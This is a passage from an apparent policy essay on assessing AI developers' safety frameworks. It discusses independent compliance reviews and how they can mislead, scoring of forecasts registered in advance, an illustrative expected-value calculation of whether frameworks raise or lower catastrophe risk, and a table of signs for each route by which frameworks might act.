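In a thorough review, the reviewer breaks the framework into specific controls and checks each one. Company charts show who is supposed to be responsible, internal reports show which procedures exist, interviews show whether staff follow them, and the technical systems show whether the safeguards are switched on. Checking the technical systems might have revealed that Anthropic's biological filters were not running on its contractor platforms, which the company had missed in its own reports.

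Homewood and colleagues found no obvious candidate to review compliance. Large accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about advanced AI, while organisations such as METR understand the models but had never done a compliance review. Under one of the paper's more ambitious options, the two kinds of organisation would review an AI company together every year. The AI company would publish the overall result and give important outsiders a private summary.

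Such reviews can mislead. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client may pass a company that deserves to fail, particularly if the reviewer also sells it other services. Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change or have signed confidentiality agreements. The company's lawyers also have a reason to limit what the reviewer sees, because a written finding that managers knew about a danger and did little could help someone sue for negligence. A reviewer cannot test a promise so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy it. OpenAI's first framework, for instance, described its risk thresholds as "speculative". Reviewers could at least publish the share of promises that were too vague to check.

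Without reviews, breaches come to light haphazardly. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) predicts that enforcement of the Californian law will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A count of known breaches would then reflect how closely people were watching as well as how companies behaved. The independent organisations that California is now setting up could help, but *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) describes their job as testing models before release. A model can pass these tests even if its developer ignored its own procedures.

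Annual reviews would provide the best evidence on testing capacity because they would show whether the staff and systems exist and keep working, though not whether a company would have developed that capacity anyway. A clean review also does not prove that risk fell, as the outside certification of chemical companies showed.

### Registering predictions in advance

Supporters and critics of frameworks can usually both explain an event in a way that fits their view after it happens. If a company strengthens its safeguards after a rival does, supporters can attribute the change to a norm and critics to the company's own test results. This would be harder if each side had written down beforehand what it expected, by when, and how likely it thought that was.

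Suppose a supporter gives a 70 per cent chance that at least two of Anthropic's rivals will publish risk reports beyond what any law requires by the end of 2027, and a critic gives it 20 per cent. A common score for such forecasts is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the reports appear, the supporter scores 0.09 and the critic 0.64. If they do not, the supporter scores 0.49 and the critic 0.04. One forecast proves little, but a few dozen would show whose view of the industry is more accurate.

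*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* suggests having experts grade frameworks, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. Researchers could collect experts' probabilities for these effects in the same way. This method suits norms and the influence of test results on governments, where the main dispute is about how people will react.

According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), California will begin annual reports on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General will begin annual reports on whistleblower disclosures. Both will be anonymised, so they cannot be used to compare companies, but people can still predict the totals. Forecasts of what would have happened without frameworks cannot be scored, because nobody will ever observe it.

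### A worked calculation

Even rough estimates for each link can be combined to see whether frameworks are likely to do more good than harm. All the numbers below are invented, and the example follows the route from frameworks to law:

- There is a 30 per cent chance that frameworks cause a new rule to appear in a law (0.3).
- If they do, there is a 40 per cent chance that the rule would not have come anyway (0.4).
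- If it would not, there is a 20 per cent chance that the rule changes what developers decide (0.2).
- If it does, the new decisions cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 per cent (0.1).

The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0024, a relative cut in risk of 0.24 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe were 5 per cent, it would fall to 4.988 per cent.

If there is also a 5 per cent chance that frameworks displace a stronger law, which would have cut the risk by 10 per cent, the expected increase in risk is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent. That is about twice the 0.24 per cent benefit, so on balance the frameworks raise risk by 0.26 per cent. They break even if the chance of displacing the law is 2.4 per cent, since 0.024 × 0.1 = 0.0024. No study described here could distinguish a 2 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance, so even the direction of the overall effect may remain in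 doubt.

Delaying a stronger law would do less harm than permanently displacing it. If the law arrived two years late in a ten-year period of evenly spread risk, the delay would remove only a fifth of its benefit. The expected loss would fall to 0.1 per cent, and the frameworks would lower risk on balance.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier links hold. The 20 per cent has to be the chance that a rule changes decisions, given that frameworks caused the rule and it would not have come anyway. People often estimate each link as an average over all circumstances and then multiply, which treats the links as independent. They probably are not, because a government that worries about AI is more likely both to pass a rule and to enforce it.

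Suppose the government is equally likely to be attentive or indifferent. The first three links have probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.35 if it is attentive, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 if it is indifferent. The averages are still 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, but all three links now hold 10.5 per cent of the time in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second, an average of 5.3 per cent instead of 2.4. The expected benefit rises to 0.53 per cent, just above the expected harm from displacement, so the frameworks now lower risk slightly. The chance of displacing a law may also depend on the government, so a careful estimate would calculate both the benefit and the harm for each kind of government before averaging.

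Adding up the effects of several routes requires similar care. If a test result persuades officials to support a law that also copies a framework, the total should include that law's benefit only once.

### What to look for

Researchers can already look for signs of each route. The last row of the table covers the main way frameworks might raise risk.

| Route | Sign that it works | Sign that it does not |
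|---|---|---|
| Building testing capacity | A team hired for one threshold finds a different danger, and managers delay a release because of it | Outside reviewers still reject the company's reasoning after several rounds of reports |
| Informing governments | Officials cite a company's test result as their reason for acting, before any accident | Officials act only after accidents and take their facts from the press |
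| Spreading norms | A company adopts a rival's costly practice and credits the rival, though no law requires it | A company drops a safeguard and cites a rival's weaker one |
| Giving lawmakers a text to copy | A law copies a framework's rule, and developers change their conduct to comply | Developers rewrite their promises in vaguer terms once the law makes them binding |
| Crowding out stronger law | Legislators drop a rule that had enough votes and give voluntary frameworks as the reason | Legislators pass the rule even though the companies it covers already have frameworks |
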